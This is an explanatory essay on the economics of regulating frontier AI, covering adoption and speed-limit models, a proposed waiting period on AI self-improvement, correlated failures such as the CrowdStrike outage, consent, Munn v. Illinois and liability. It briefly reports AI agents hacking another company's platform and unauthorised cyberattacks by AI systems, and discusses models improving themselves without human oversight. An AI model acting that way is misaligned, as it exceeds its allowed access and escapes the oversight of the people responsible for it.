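Gans's model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and a harmful technology also does damage of 5. Adoption is irreversible, and there is no discounting. In the last column, researchers have a 50 per cent chance of discovering the harm in the first period, however few people use the technology.

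| Chance that it is harmful | Best first-period share if nobody can learn | If people learn by use | If people learn by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | 100% | 71% | 0% |
| 22 per cent | 0% | 44% | 0% |

At 15 per cent, the technology looks worthwhile on average, because 1 − (0.15 × 5) = 0.25. A planner who could learn nothing would release it to everyone. One who learns by use should hold some of it back, so that bad news comes while there are still people to protect. At 22 per cent, the average is 1 − (0.22 × 5) = −0.1, and a planner who could learn nothing would refuse it. But one who learns by use should still release it to 44 per cent, because there is no other way to find out whether it is safe. For these numbers the best share is

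½ + (average net benefit) ÷ (2 × chance of harm × net loss if harmful)

where the net loss is 5 − 1 = 4.

If people could abandon the technology after bad news, learning by use would be a reason for releasing it to everyone immediately in both rows. Gans therefore concludes that learning by use is generally a reason for faster adoption, though irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more cautious.

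The weak point is Gans's assumption that a release to 1 per cent of people has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the harm. In the earlier example of a billion people, a trial on 1 per cent was almost certain to reveal it. The assumption suits harms that appear only when a technology is widely used. For harms that affect individuals at random, a small trial provides most of the information, so there is little reason to start by releasing the technology to 44 per cent of people.

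Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a policy closer to this. The regulator either releases an AI system immediately or tests it in a sandbox, a controlled trial. It then uses the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They find that taxes alone don't achieve the best result, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them expects. Gans also favours small experiments, and in the opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) he recommends running them, rather than pausing, while people can still limit the damage.

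Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman largely about facts that could differ from one harm to another. Laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way in use as in the test, as many medicines and building materials do, but less well when the outcome depends on how people respond. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but changes people's behaviour more widely once in general use.

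### Regulating a firm that knows more than the regulator

Both of these models assume a planner who knows how information will arrive. A real regulator often doesn't know what a firm has found out, or even whether the firm can find out. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for a rule that protects society however the firm learns.

In a 2024 model, a firm learns about a dangerous technology only by developing it further. The best rule in the model is a fixed fee for taking part and a hard limit on how far development can go. Progress below the limit is not taxed, so the firm is free to respond to what it learns, including bad news. The limit protects society from "weak optimism", in which the firm is hopeful enough to continue but a regulator with the same information would stop.

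Suppose society gains 10 if a technology is safe and loses 10 if it isn't, while the firm developing it gains 10 if it is safe but loses only 2 if it isn't. The firm will continue as long as the chance of safety is above about 17 per cent (2 ÷ 12), but society needs that chance to be above 50 per cent. If the firm's estimate rises from 20 to 40 per cent as months pass without an accident, the firm has good reason to continue throughout, even though society would be better off if it stopped. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that many other rules, including a tax that rises in proportion to development, leave society exposed to unlimited losses in the worst case.

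### How an adaptive speed limit works

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add time to the model, so that people can learn by waiting as well as by using the technology. In each period, a firm chooses how far to develop or deploy a technology, but it can never go below the level it has already reached. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and expanding it increases the benefit or harm. The firm knows everything the regulator knows, and perhaps more.

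The firm is more willing to gamble than society is, either because it bears less of the harm, as in the example above, or because it captures a larger share of the gains.

Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator uses only its own information to work out how far it would take the technology in each period if it ran the project itself. It then makes that path the firm's upper limit. The firm pays no tax below the limit and may not go above it. The regulator raises the limit faster if reassuring evidence arrives, from use or from the passage of time, and holds it where it is if the evidence is worrying.

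Theorem 1 proves that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee. A rule's worst case is the outcome for society when the firm has the private information and preferences that make that outcome as bad as possible. The firm might know nothing the regulator doesn't. In that case, no rule can do better than letting the regulator run the project, so no rule can guarantee society more than it would get with the regulator in charge.

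The speed limit does guarantee that much. If the firm goes all the way to the limit, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stays below it, the firm has either learned something discouraging or wants to wait and learn more. Because the firm is keener to gamble than society is, any reason that holds it back is also a good enough reason for society to hold back. Most of the proof shows that this is still true when the firm also considers later periods.

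The speed limit comes with a worst-case guarantee, but it may not give the best result on average. A regulator who knew exactly how a firm learned might be able to design a better rule. The speed limit is for regulators who don't know this and don't want to rely heavily on a guess.

Theorem 2 is about whether the regulator will keep to its own rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology grows in a finite number of steps, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of the rules with the best guarantee that the regulator never has reason to replace partway through. If a rule instead taxed the firm less as it got closer to the limit, the firm would have a reason to keep expanding even when its own information favoured stopping. Partway through, the regulator could do better by replacing that rule with one that levelled out the tax.

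Waiting can also give people time to make a technology safer, for example by developing a vaccine or passing a law. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that both theorems still hold if a harmful technology can become beneficial in this way, even if harms become harder to fix as the technology grows.

### What the speed-limit model leaves out

The regulator in this model always wants what is best for society. Theorem 2 shows that such a regulator has no reason to abandon the limit, but it does not apply to one who gives in to lobbying.

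The model also includes only one firm. A firm with rivals might go right up to the limit for fear of falling behind, even if its own research gave it reason to slow down. Society would then lose the benefit of the firm's own caution but still have the limit. If some rivals are in countries the regulator can't reach, the limit restrains only some firms, and the technology can still grow past it elsewhere.

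Enforcement is also assumed to be perfect, meaning the regulator can see exactly how far the firm has gone and the penalty for going further is infinite. In practice, penalties are finite, and it isn't obvious what a regulator should measure. The number of users, the training compute and a model's capabilities can rise at different rates, so a firm could keep one down while another grows.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them. They don't claim that AI already needs a speed limit. In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. Their paper is dated June 2026, before that summer's unauthorised cyberattacks by AI systems.

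The table below sets out the assumptions behind the four models' different advice.

| Model | How people learn | Does the firm know more than the regulator? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | No | Adopt slowly, and usually more slowly if progress is fast and the possible damage is large |
| Gans | Mainly by use | No | Adopt faster if people can reverse it, and more carefully if they can't |
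| Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024 | By development | Yes | Set a hard limit, and move it if the regulator learns more |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026 | By use and by waiting | Yes | Limit growth in each period, and revise the limit as evidence arrives |

### The proposal to make new AI models wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He opposes stopping AI development altogether because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and thinks the benefits are great. But he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He says models can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

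Dario proposes a waiting period during which a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would be barred from helping to improve future ones (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could extend it substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei has said the company may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. The Straits Times also reports that METR, a non-profit that assesses AI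 systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

The main argument for waiting is that people can learn without building anything more powerful. In an essay that September, Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He thought even one or two extra years before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment.

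A waiting period limits how quickly one generation of models can help to build the next. If a company must wait 90 days before using each model to help build its successor, there can be at most about four such steps a year, compared with six for a 60-day wait and 26 for a 14-day wait. The rule doesn't limit how much more capable each new model is, so a company could take fewer but larger steps. It might also make many small improvements and claim that none was "significantly greater". The speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model would restrict the total increase in each period, however many steps the company took.

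### Where would the number of days come from?

None of the economic models produces a figure of 14, 60 or 90 days. Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration covers decades of adoption across a whole economy. Gans's periods have no fixed length. Koh and Sanguanmoo show what form a limit should take but do not estimate its size for AI or anything else.

A simple calculation shows what a regulator would need to know. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw, and that missing the flaw would do as much harm as 10,000 days of delay. Testers are equally likely to find the flaw on any day until they do find it. The best time to stop waiting is when another day's chance of finding it is no longer worth another day's delay. That gives

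best wait = *T* × ln(*p* × *H* ÷ *T*)

where *T* is the average number of days that testers need to find a flaw, *p* is the chance that there is one, *H* is the harm measured in days of delay, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Average time to find a flaw | Best wait if the harm equals 10,000 days of delay | Best wait if it equals 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 57 days | 78 days |
| 180 days | 19 days | 144 days |

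The best waiting period can be anywhere from 19 to 144 days, based on invented but plausible numbers. Slower testing can call for a shorter wait if each day reveals too little to justify the delay, or a much longer one if the harm is greater. The most useful evidence would be a record of how long testers have taken to find serious flaws in earlier models. If the average is 30 days, testers would find about 37 per cent of such flaws during a 14-day wait and about 86 per cent during a 60-day wait. If the average is 180 days, they would find about 7 and 28 per cent.

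### Is the wait too short, or a mistake altogether?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, welcomes waiting periods but wants longer ones. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five. If Anthropic kept its 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Estimates of the delay also don't settle how long the wait should be.

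Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time people need. Amodei thinks the risks can be very small if people make the right choices. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make them that small, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. If Lifland is right about the time needed, waiting weeks would not be enough.

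Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is harsher. He had already compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After seeing the 14-day rule, Häggström changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He thinks the driver needs to stop. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that self-improvement takes six more generations of Anthropic's models to run its course. Six 14-day waits would total just 12 weeks.

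The comparison is fair only if Häggström is right about how close the danger is. But it does show a weakness in any fixed waiting period, which ends on schedule whether or not anyone has learned anything. The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can hold the limit where it is for as long as the evidence is bad. Amodei's proposal is closer to their model than Anthropic's own rule, because an outside agency could extend the wait.

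Others object to giving an agency that power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects that regulating frontier developers would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. His first point is also a serious objection to the economic models, which assume a regulator who shares society's goals.

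Competition may be the greater practical difficulty. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. If Lifland's estimates are right, a US-only wait of 60 to 90 days could use up more than half of a six-month lead by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. If only one American company had to wait, it could lose its lead over its domestic rivals much sooner.

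## Why does it matter that a few firms affect many people?

Waiting periods for frontier models would bind only a handful of companies. The number of people those companies affect is, by itself, a weaker reason for singling them out than it seems, though it is the reason people usually give. A small firm's customers matter as much as a large firm's, and there are many more small firms.

Suppose 100 million people depend on a service. They might be split equally among 100 independent firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, or a single firm with the same chance of failing might serve them all. If a failure hurts only the firm's own customers, both cases average one million victims a year.

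| In a given year | 100 independent firms | One firm |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of victims | 1 million | 1 million |
| Chance of any victims | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of at least 5 million victims | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that most people are victims | Practically zero | 1% |

The two arrangements are equally bad if each victim loses the same amount however many others suffer, as is roughly true of a faulty kettle that the shop can replace. A single firm is worse when society can absorb small losses but not large ones. Suppose the country can look after 5 million people by other means, such as spare hospital beds or paper records. An average of about 600 people a year would then be left without help with 100 firms, and 950,000 with one.

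People also learn less from a single firm's record. Over ten years the 100 firms would have about ten failures, and engineers could study each one. The single firm would have a 90 per cent chance of no failures, so engineers would probably have none to study, and the first one would affect everyone.

### Separate firms that fail together

These figures hold only if the 100 firms fail independently. If they all buy a component from one supplier, they may all fail on the same day. This is correlated failure, in which many people are harmed at once because they depend on the same system. If half of each firm's 1 per cent risk comes from the shared component, there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year that everyone loses the service together, even though customers have 100 firms to choose from.

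On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American company whose Falcon software protects business computers from hackers, sent out an update to help Falcon detect new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update contained an error, and a bug in the company's checking software let it through. Windows computers that received the update crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to fix many of them in person.

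Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. But some of those computers ran hospitals, banks and airports, and airlines cancelled about 5,000 flights that day. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports an estimate by Parametrix, an insurer, that the outage disrupted a quarter of the 500 largest American companies, including every airline among them, and cost the 500 a total of $5.4 billion.

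CrowdStrike had only about 15 per cent of the market for security software, a share that would not normally suggest a monopoly, but its customers included 298 of those 500 companies. A law that identified high-leverage actors by market share could easily have missed it.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of the outage in American hospitals' internet connections and found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals for which it had data. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. The researchers could see that a service had stopped responding, but not whether any patient was harmed. Most disruptions ended within six hours, though about 8 per cent lasted more than two days.

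The damage from CrowdStrike's update was mostly reversible. By 29 July, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online again, according to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Companies that used different systems had much less to recover from. Parametrix found that only 21 per cent of the large software and IT companies had outages, because most of that industry runs on Linux, which the update didn't affect.

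CrowdStrike could have prevented most of the damage with a simple precaution, releasing the update in stages. It already did this for new versions of Falcon, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It didn't do this for the smaller, more frequent updates that define what Falcon looks for, because those have to keep up with new attacks. If the faulty update had gone to 1 per cent of the machines first, it might have crashed 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to stage these smaller updates too. A rule requiring staged updates could have brought that change earlier, but it would have left some customers exposed to new attacks for a little longer each time.

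### Can a shared system do harm when nothing breaks?

A single disease can wipe out a region's crop if its farmers all plant the same variety. By analogy, computer scientists speak of "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can lead to worse decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces and never breaks down.

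In their model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms.

Suppose there are three candidates, and one is much better than the others. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 60 per cent of the time, second 25 per cent of the time and last 15 per cent of the time. An algorithm is slightly more accurate, with figures of 64, 24 and 12 per cent.

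If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the best candidate whenever the algorithm ranks her in the top two, which is 88 per cent of the time. If they use their own recruiters, the first firm hires her 60 per cent of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter judges the remaining two candidates afresh and picks her 72.5 per cent of the time. One of the firms therefore hires her 0.60 + (0.40 × 0.725) = 89 per cent of the time, so the two recruiters together do better than the algorithm, although each is less accurate.

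Neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiter, though. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm has a 44 per cent chance of hiring the best candidate if it uses the algorithm too, and 43 per cent if it doesn't. So each firm sensibly keeps the algorithm, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had adopted it.

The loss in this example is tiny, and there is a limit to how large it can get. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, extended the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. They proved that when every firm acts in its own interest, the firms together still get at least half of the best possible total value from their hires. The proof assumes, roughly, that every source of advice is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If the advice is badly biased, the loss can be much larger.

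This result is reassuring about everyday decisions, but the worst outcome in the model is that firms hire mediocre people. It is no reason to worry less about a shared system crashing or an attacker taking it over. Those sudden failures are the better argument for regulating shared systems.

### Do different companies' AI models fail independently?

A hospital worried about relying on one AI company could use a second company's model to check the first company's model, but this helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

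*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, when two models were both wrong they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. More accurate models may therefore be less likely to catch one another's mistakes.

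Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3 per cent would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the gap is a problem.

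Models may also agree on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions partly because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this across 38 models and still found more agreement than chance would produce. It also measured how similarly the models wrote, based on how much of one model's text a compression program could predict from another's. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the most agreement possible), the excess agreement fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing models that write differently might therefore reduce shared errors, though it wouldn't eliminate them.

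Several copies of one model are worth little more than a single copy. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures this with the effective number of independent forecasters, a standard quantity in statistics:

effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of forecasters and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters.

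*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. This is weaker evidence of shared flaws than it seems. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, they make the same error without sharing a flaw.

These experiments show that a regulator shouldn't assume that five companies provide five independent safeguards. However, none of them tested whether different companies' models would fail on the same day or be vulnerable to the same attack.

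### People who never agreed to the risk

A patient whose hospital lost access to its scans in July 2024 had probably never heard of CrowdStrike, let alone agreed to depend on it. Many people think it is wrong to impose a risk on someone without their consent, even if the risk is small and no harm results.

A company that paid for every injury it caused would still have decided for other people, without their consent, how much danger they should live with. This problem of consent is separate from the external costs that the legal scholar Noam Kolt attributes to AI developers.

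A strict right not to be put at risk without consent would forbid almost everything, including driving to work. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a more workable standard in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). Roughly, it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving may pass this test because most people both impose the risk and benefit from the roads. A frontier developer's risks are more one-sided, since its staff can endanger a farmer in Malawi who has no comparable way to endanger them. The farmer may still benefit from the technology, for instance through better medicines, so the developer might still meet Hansson's standard.

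The more people a technology puts at risk, the harder it is to get their consent. Someone who wants to keep bees can ask the neighbours, but no company can negotiate with a hundred million people. The nearest practical substitute is a vote in a legislature. This is an argument for letting the legislature decide, not for strict rules, since the legislature might decide to accept the risk.

Philosophers in the republican tradition make a related argument about power. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel and nobody could stop him.

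A firm that can cut off a service people can't do without, or change its terms overnight, has something like the power Pettit describes. It has that power even if it behaves well, though rules that people can enforce and contest would remove it. Pettit counts only interference that is at least partly deliberate, so his idea applies less well to accidents, such as CrowdStrike crashing people's computers.

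A firm also has less power over customers who can easily switch to a rival. But switching can't protect bystanders, because someone who has never used an AI model could still be infected by a pathogen made with the help of one.

### When is a decision big enough to inspect?

Large firms can be worth inspecting even if society could absorb their failures, because much of the cost of an inspection is the same however many people it protects.

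In the earlier example of a service with 100 million customers, suppose a failure costs each customer $100, and a thorough safety review costs $5 million per firm and halves the chance of failure from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If one firm serves all the customers, the review prevents an average of 100 million × 0.005 × $100 = $50 million of harm, ten times its cost. If 100 firms serve one million customers each, a review of one firm prevents only $500,000 of harm. Reviewing all 100 would cost $500 million and prevent the same $50 million of harm.

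A review is therefore worthwhile if

people affected × reduction in risk × harm per person > cost of review

Two things weaken this argument. A large firm can spread the cost of a safety department over more customers, so it may already be safer. If its chance of failure is only 0.1 per cent, halving that chance prevents just $5 million of harm, and the review barely pays for itself. The cost of delay also grows with the number of customers. If each day of waiting costs each customer two cents, delaying the large firm costs $2 million a day, and a review that prevents $50 million of harm stops being worthwhile after about 22 days.

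As the comparison with restaurant kitchens showed, having few firms also makes a regulator's work easier. Its inspectors can get to know each company, and may even have a desk in the building. This makes regulation more likely to succeed where there is already a good reason for it, but it isn't a reason to regulate by itself.

Officials can also put informal pressure on an industry more easily when it has only a few firms. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, while the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after private negotiations. Such quick action would be almost impossible in an industry with thousands of firms. But the paper cites two legal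 scholars who regard regulation by presidential pressure as less transparent, accountable and stable than laws. On Pettit's view, it could also replace the firms' arbitrary power with the president's.

### The grain elevators of Chicago

American courts faced a version of this question in the 1870s, when farmers across the Midwest sent their grain to Chicago by rail. The grain had to pass through elevators, warehouses that stored it and loaded it for the journey east. According to the University of Groningen's *Supreme Court Case*, nine firms controlled this business and fixed its prices together.

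The farmers organised, and in 1871 the Illinois legislature set a maximum charge for storing grain. The opening of the later Supreme Court opinion, reproduced in Ruhr University Bochum's *Munn v. Illinois, 1877*, shows that the case concerned warehouses in places with at least 100,000 inhabitants, which in practice meant Chicago.

One of the firms was Munn & Scott. Ira Munn and George Scott had started in 1844 with a country warehouse that held about 8,000 bushels, according to American Heritage, and Munn opened a 200,000-bushel elevator in Chicago in 1856. The state prosecuted the firm for operating without the licence that the new law required, and a court fined it $100. Munn argued that the law took the owners' property without due process because it stopped them from setting their own prices.

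The Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two on 1 March 1877. Chief Justice Morrison Waite borrowed the phrase "affected with a public interest" from Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge who had written about the owners of wharves and cranes in ports. Hale thought the phrase applied to a wharf that everyone had to use because the port had no other, and that its owner could therefore charge no more than a reasonable price. Waite thought the same was true of the elevator firms, because they stood at the gateway of commerce and took a toll from everyone who passed.

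Justice Stephen Field objected in dissent that the public has just as much interest in the houses people live in, so the same reasoning would let a legislature control the price of almost anything. This is still a good objection to any rule based only on how many people a firm affects. Waite's answer worked for the elevators mainly because farmers had no practical way to avoid using them.

The Court reaffirmed the doctrine in 1892, in a case about New York grain elevators (summarised by Justia), and extended it to fire insurance in 1914. But it barred states from regulating interstate railway rates in 1886, and in 1898 it required them to let railways earn a fair return. In the 1920s the justices used Waite's phrase to strike down price controls on theatre tickets, employment agencies and petrol, ruling that those businesses were not "affected with a public interest".

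That ended in 1934, when the Court in *Nebbia v. New York* upheld the conviction of a grocer who had sold milk below the legal minimum price. The Court said there was no closed category of businesses affected with a public interest, and that a state could regulate prices in any industry if it had a reasonable purpose and didn't act arbitrarily. American legislatures therefore no longer need to show that an industry is concentrated before regulating its prices, though concentration may still be a good reason to do so.

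*Munn* is a better precedent for regulating market power than for regulating dangerous technologies, because the elevator firms overcharged farmers, and money can compensate for that. But the case shows that judges accepted control of a bottleneck as a reason for public oversight long before anyone worried about software.

### What about the benefits that firms don't capture?

The benefits to people outside a firm can be very large. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that between 1948 and 2001 American innovators captured only about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices. If the same is true of AI, a developer may be too cautious because it receives so little of the benefit.

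In the first section's example, a firm stood to earn $2 billion from a release that might cause $500 billion of damage. The firm would bear $20 billion of that damage, so it would go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below 10 per cent. If the firm's $2 billion is 2.2 per cent of the total benefit, the release is worth about $91 billion to society, which justifies the risk if the chance of disaster is below about 18 per cent (91 ÷ 500). At 15 per cent, the firm would refuse to release a product that is good for society on average.

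In general, a firm is too willing to take a risk only if its share of the benefits is larger than its share of the harm. Here the firm gets 2.2 per cent of the benefits and bears 4 per cent of the harm.

A firm can't lose more than it owns, so once the harm exceeds that amount, the firm's share shrinks as the total rises. A firm with $20 billion bears less than 2.2 per cent of the damage once the total exceeds about $900 billion, and it again becomes too willing to take the risk. Nordhaus's estimate is therefore a strong objection to strict rules for ordinary products with many users, but not to strict rules for products that could cause a catastrophe.

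His figure also covers whole innovations over half a century, not a single firm's decision to release a product. If a rival would offer much the same product six months later, releasing it now gives the public only six months of extra benefit, not the full $91 billion. Governments can also reward useful inventions with patents, prizes and research grants, without having to tolerate more danger.

### Would competition policy be a better answer?

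If the problem is that too few firms have too much power, governments could try to create more firms. Digital Planet's *Big Tech's Stranglehold on Artificial Intelligence Must Be Regulated*, written before ChatGPT existed, recommends public investment in AI, protection against harmful uses, and forward-looking use of antitrust law, which restrains monopolies. Its model is the American government's 1956 settlement with the Bell System, then a national telephone monopoly. The settlement left Bell intact but required it to license its patents to other businesses for free, and a burst of innovation followed.

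Competition would have been a good answer to the problem in *Munn*. Congress passed its first major antitrust law in 1890, and today prosecutors would probably treat nine firms that fixed prices together as an illegal cartel. More competition would also let dissatisfied customers switch to another firm, which would reduce each firm's power over them.

Breaking up a company does less to prevent correlated failure. If CrowdStrike's customers had been split among ten security companies, one bad update would have crashed far fewer computers. But if AI models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, ten developers may provide much less variety than ten independent systems would. A government that mainly wants variety could pursue it more directly by requiring hospitals and banks to keep a backup that runs on a different system.

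For some dangers, more firms would increase the risk. The first example assumed that each failure hurts only the firm's own customers. Suppose instead that any firm's failure could release a pathogen that threatens everyone. With one firm, the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent a year. With ten independent firms, each as safe as the first, it is almost 10 per cent, and with 100 it is 63 per cent. Unlike in the first example, average harm is now far lower with a single firm. Bell's remedy of making the technology freely available to everyone would be especially risky here, because it would also multiply the number of people who could misuse it.

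Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary now, but think such rules will miss problems in the markets AI depends on, including cloud computing, search engines and app stores. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety tests, encourage competition and protect people's data. The agency would sometimes have to choose between those aims. For example, it could reasonably encourage more companies to run hospital software while being much more careful about how many can build a model capable of designing a pathogen.

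## Why are lawsuits and insurance not enough?

An expert agency costs money and makes mistakes, so the first question is whether courts and insurers could do its work. A big advantage of liability is that no official needs to know how safe a product should be, because a firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes will try to work that out for itself.

How well liability works depends on the four factors in Shavell's 1984 article: knowledge of the risk, ability to pay, the chance of a lawsuit, and administrative costs. For a frontier developer, some of these factors favor liability and others don't.

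### Who knows more, and who could sue?

The main argument for liability is that it uses knowledge that firms have and regulators lack. Suppose two firms could each run a safety test that would prevent $5 million of harm on average. The test costs one firm $2 million and the other $8 million, and only the firms know these costs. If they have to pay for all the harm they cause, the firm with the cheap test runs it and the other doesn't, and society gains $3 million. A regulator who can't tell the firms apart must require the test from both or from neither. Either way society gains nothing, because requiring it from both gains $3 million at one firm and loses $3 million at the other.

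A frontier developer has this kind of advantage over any official because it trained the model, ran the internal tests and can read the logs of how people use it. But developers don't fully understand their own models, so their advantage is smaller than a chemicals company's. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a lawsuit against five AI companies, alleges that in July OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had hacked another company's platform. Governments may also know more than developers about part of the risk, such as what a terrorist group could do with a model's help. A regulator can narrow the gap by requiring a developer to hand over its test results, but a disclosure rule can't enable an insolvent firm to pay damages.

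The chance of a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. When someone is harmed after long conversations with a chatbot, the company usually has a transcript, which is better evidence than all but a few other products leave. In Florida, prosecutors read the chat logs between ChatGPT and the man accused of a 2025 campus shooting, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). But when criminals lock a hospital's files, the hospital will rarely learn which model, if any, helped them. If the criminals ran an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer has no logs either.

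If courts make a firm pay for only a quarter of the harm it causes, it has only a quarter of the incentive to be careful. Economists' usual answer is to multiply the damages by four in the cases that succeed. That works only if the firm can afford four times the damages, so this is a reason to prefer regulation for harms that are both large and hard to trace.

Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, but the saving is small when there are only five to ten firms to inspect. Lawsuits over large disasters are also expensive. Researchers at the American research institute RAND found in 2005 that people harmed by asbestos received only about 42 cents of each dollar spent on the litigation.

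Shavell concluded that activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints. For frontier AI, the most important reason for these constraints is that the developer might not be able to pay for the harm it causes.

### The judgment-proof problem

Liability doesn't fully deter a firm that is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay for all the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person can lose only $30,000 in a lawsuit, less than a third of the damage, so the threat of one deters them less than it should.

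A very rich firm can be in the same position. Suppose a firm that owns $500 billion could earn $50 billion from a decision that carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and nobody else benefits from the decision.

| | For the firm | For society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Loss in a disaster | $500 billion | $10 trillion |
| Expected loss | $5 billion | $100 billion |
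| Expected result | +$45 billion | −$50 billion |
| Highest acceptable chance of disaster | 10% | 0.5% |

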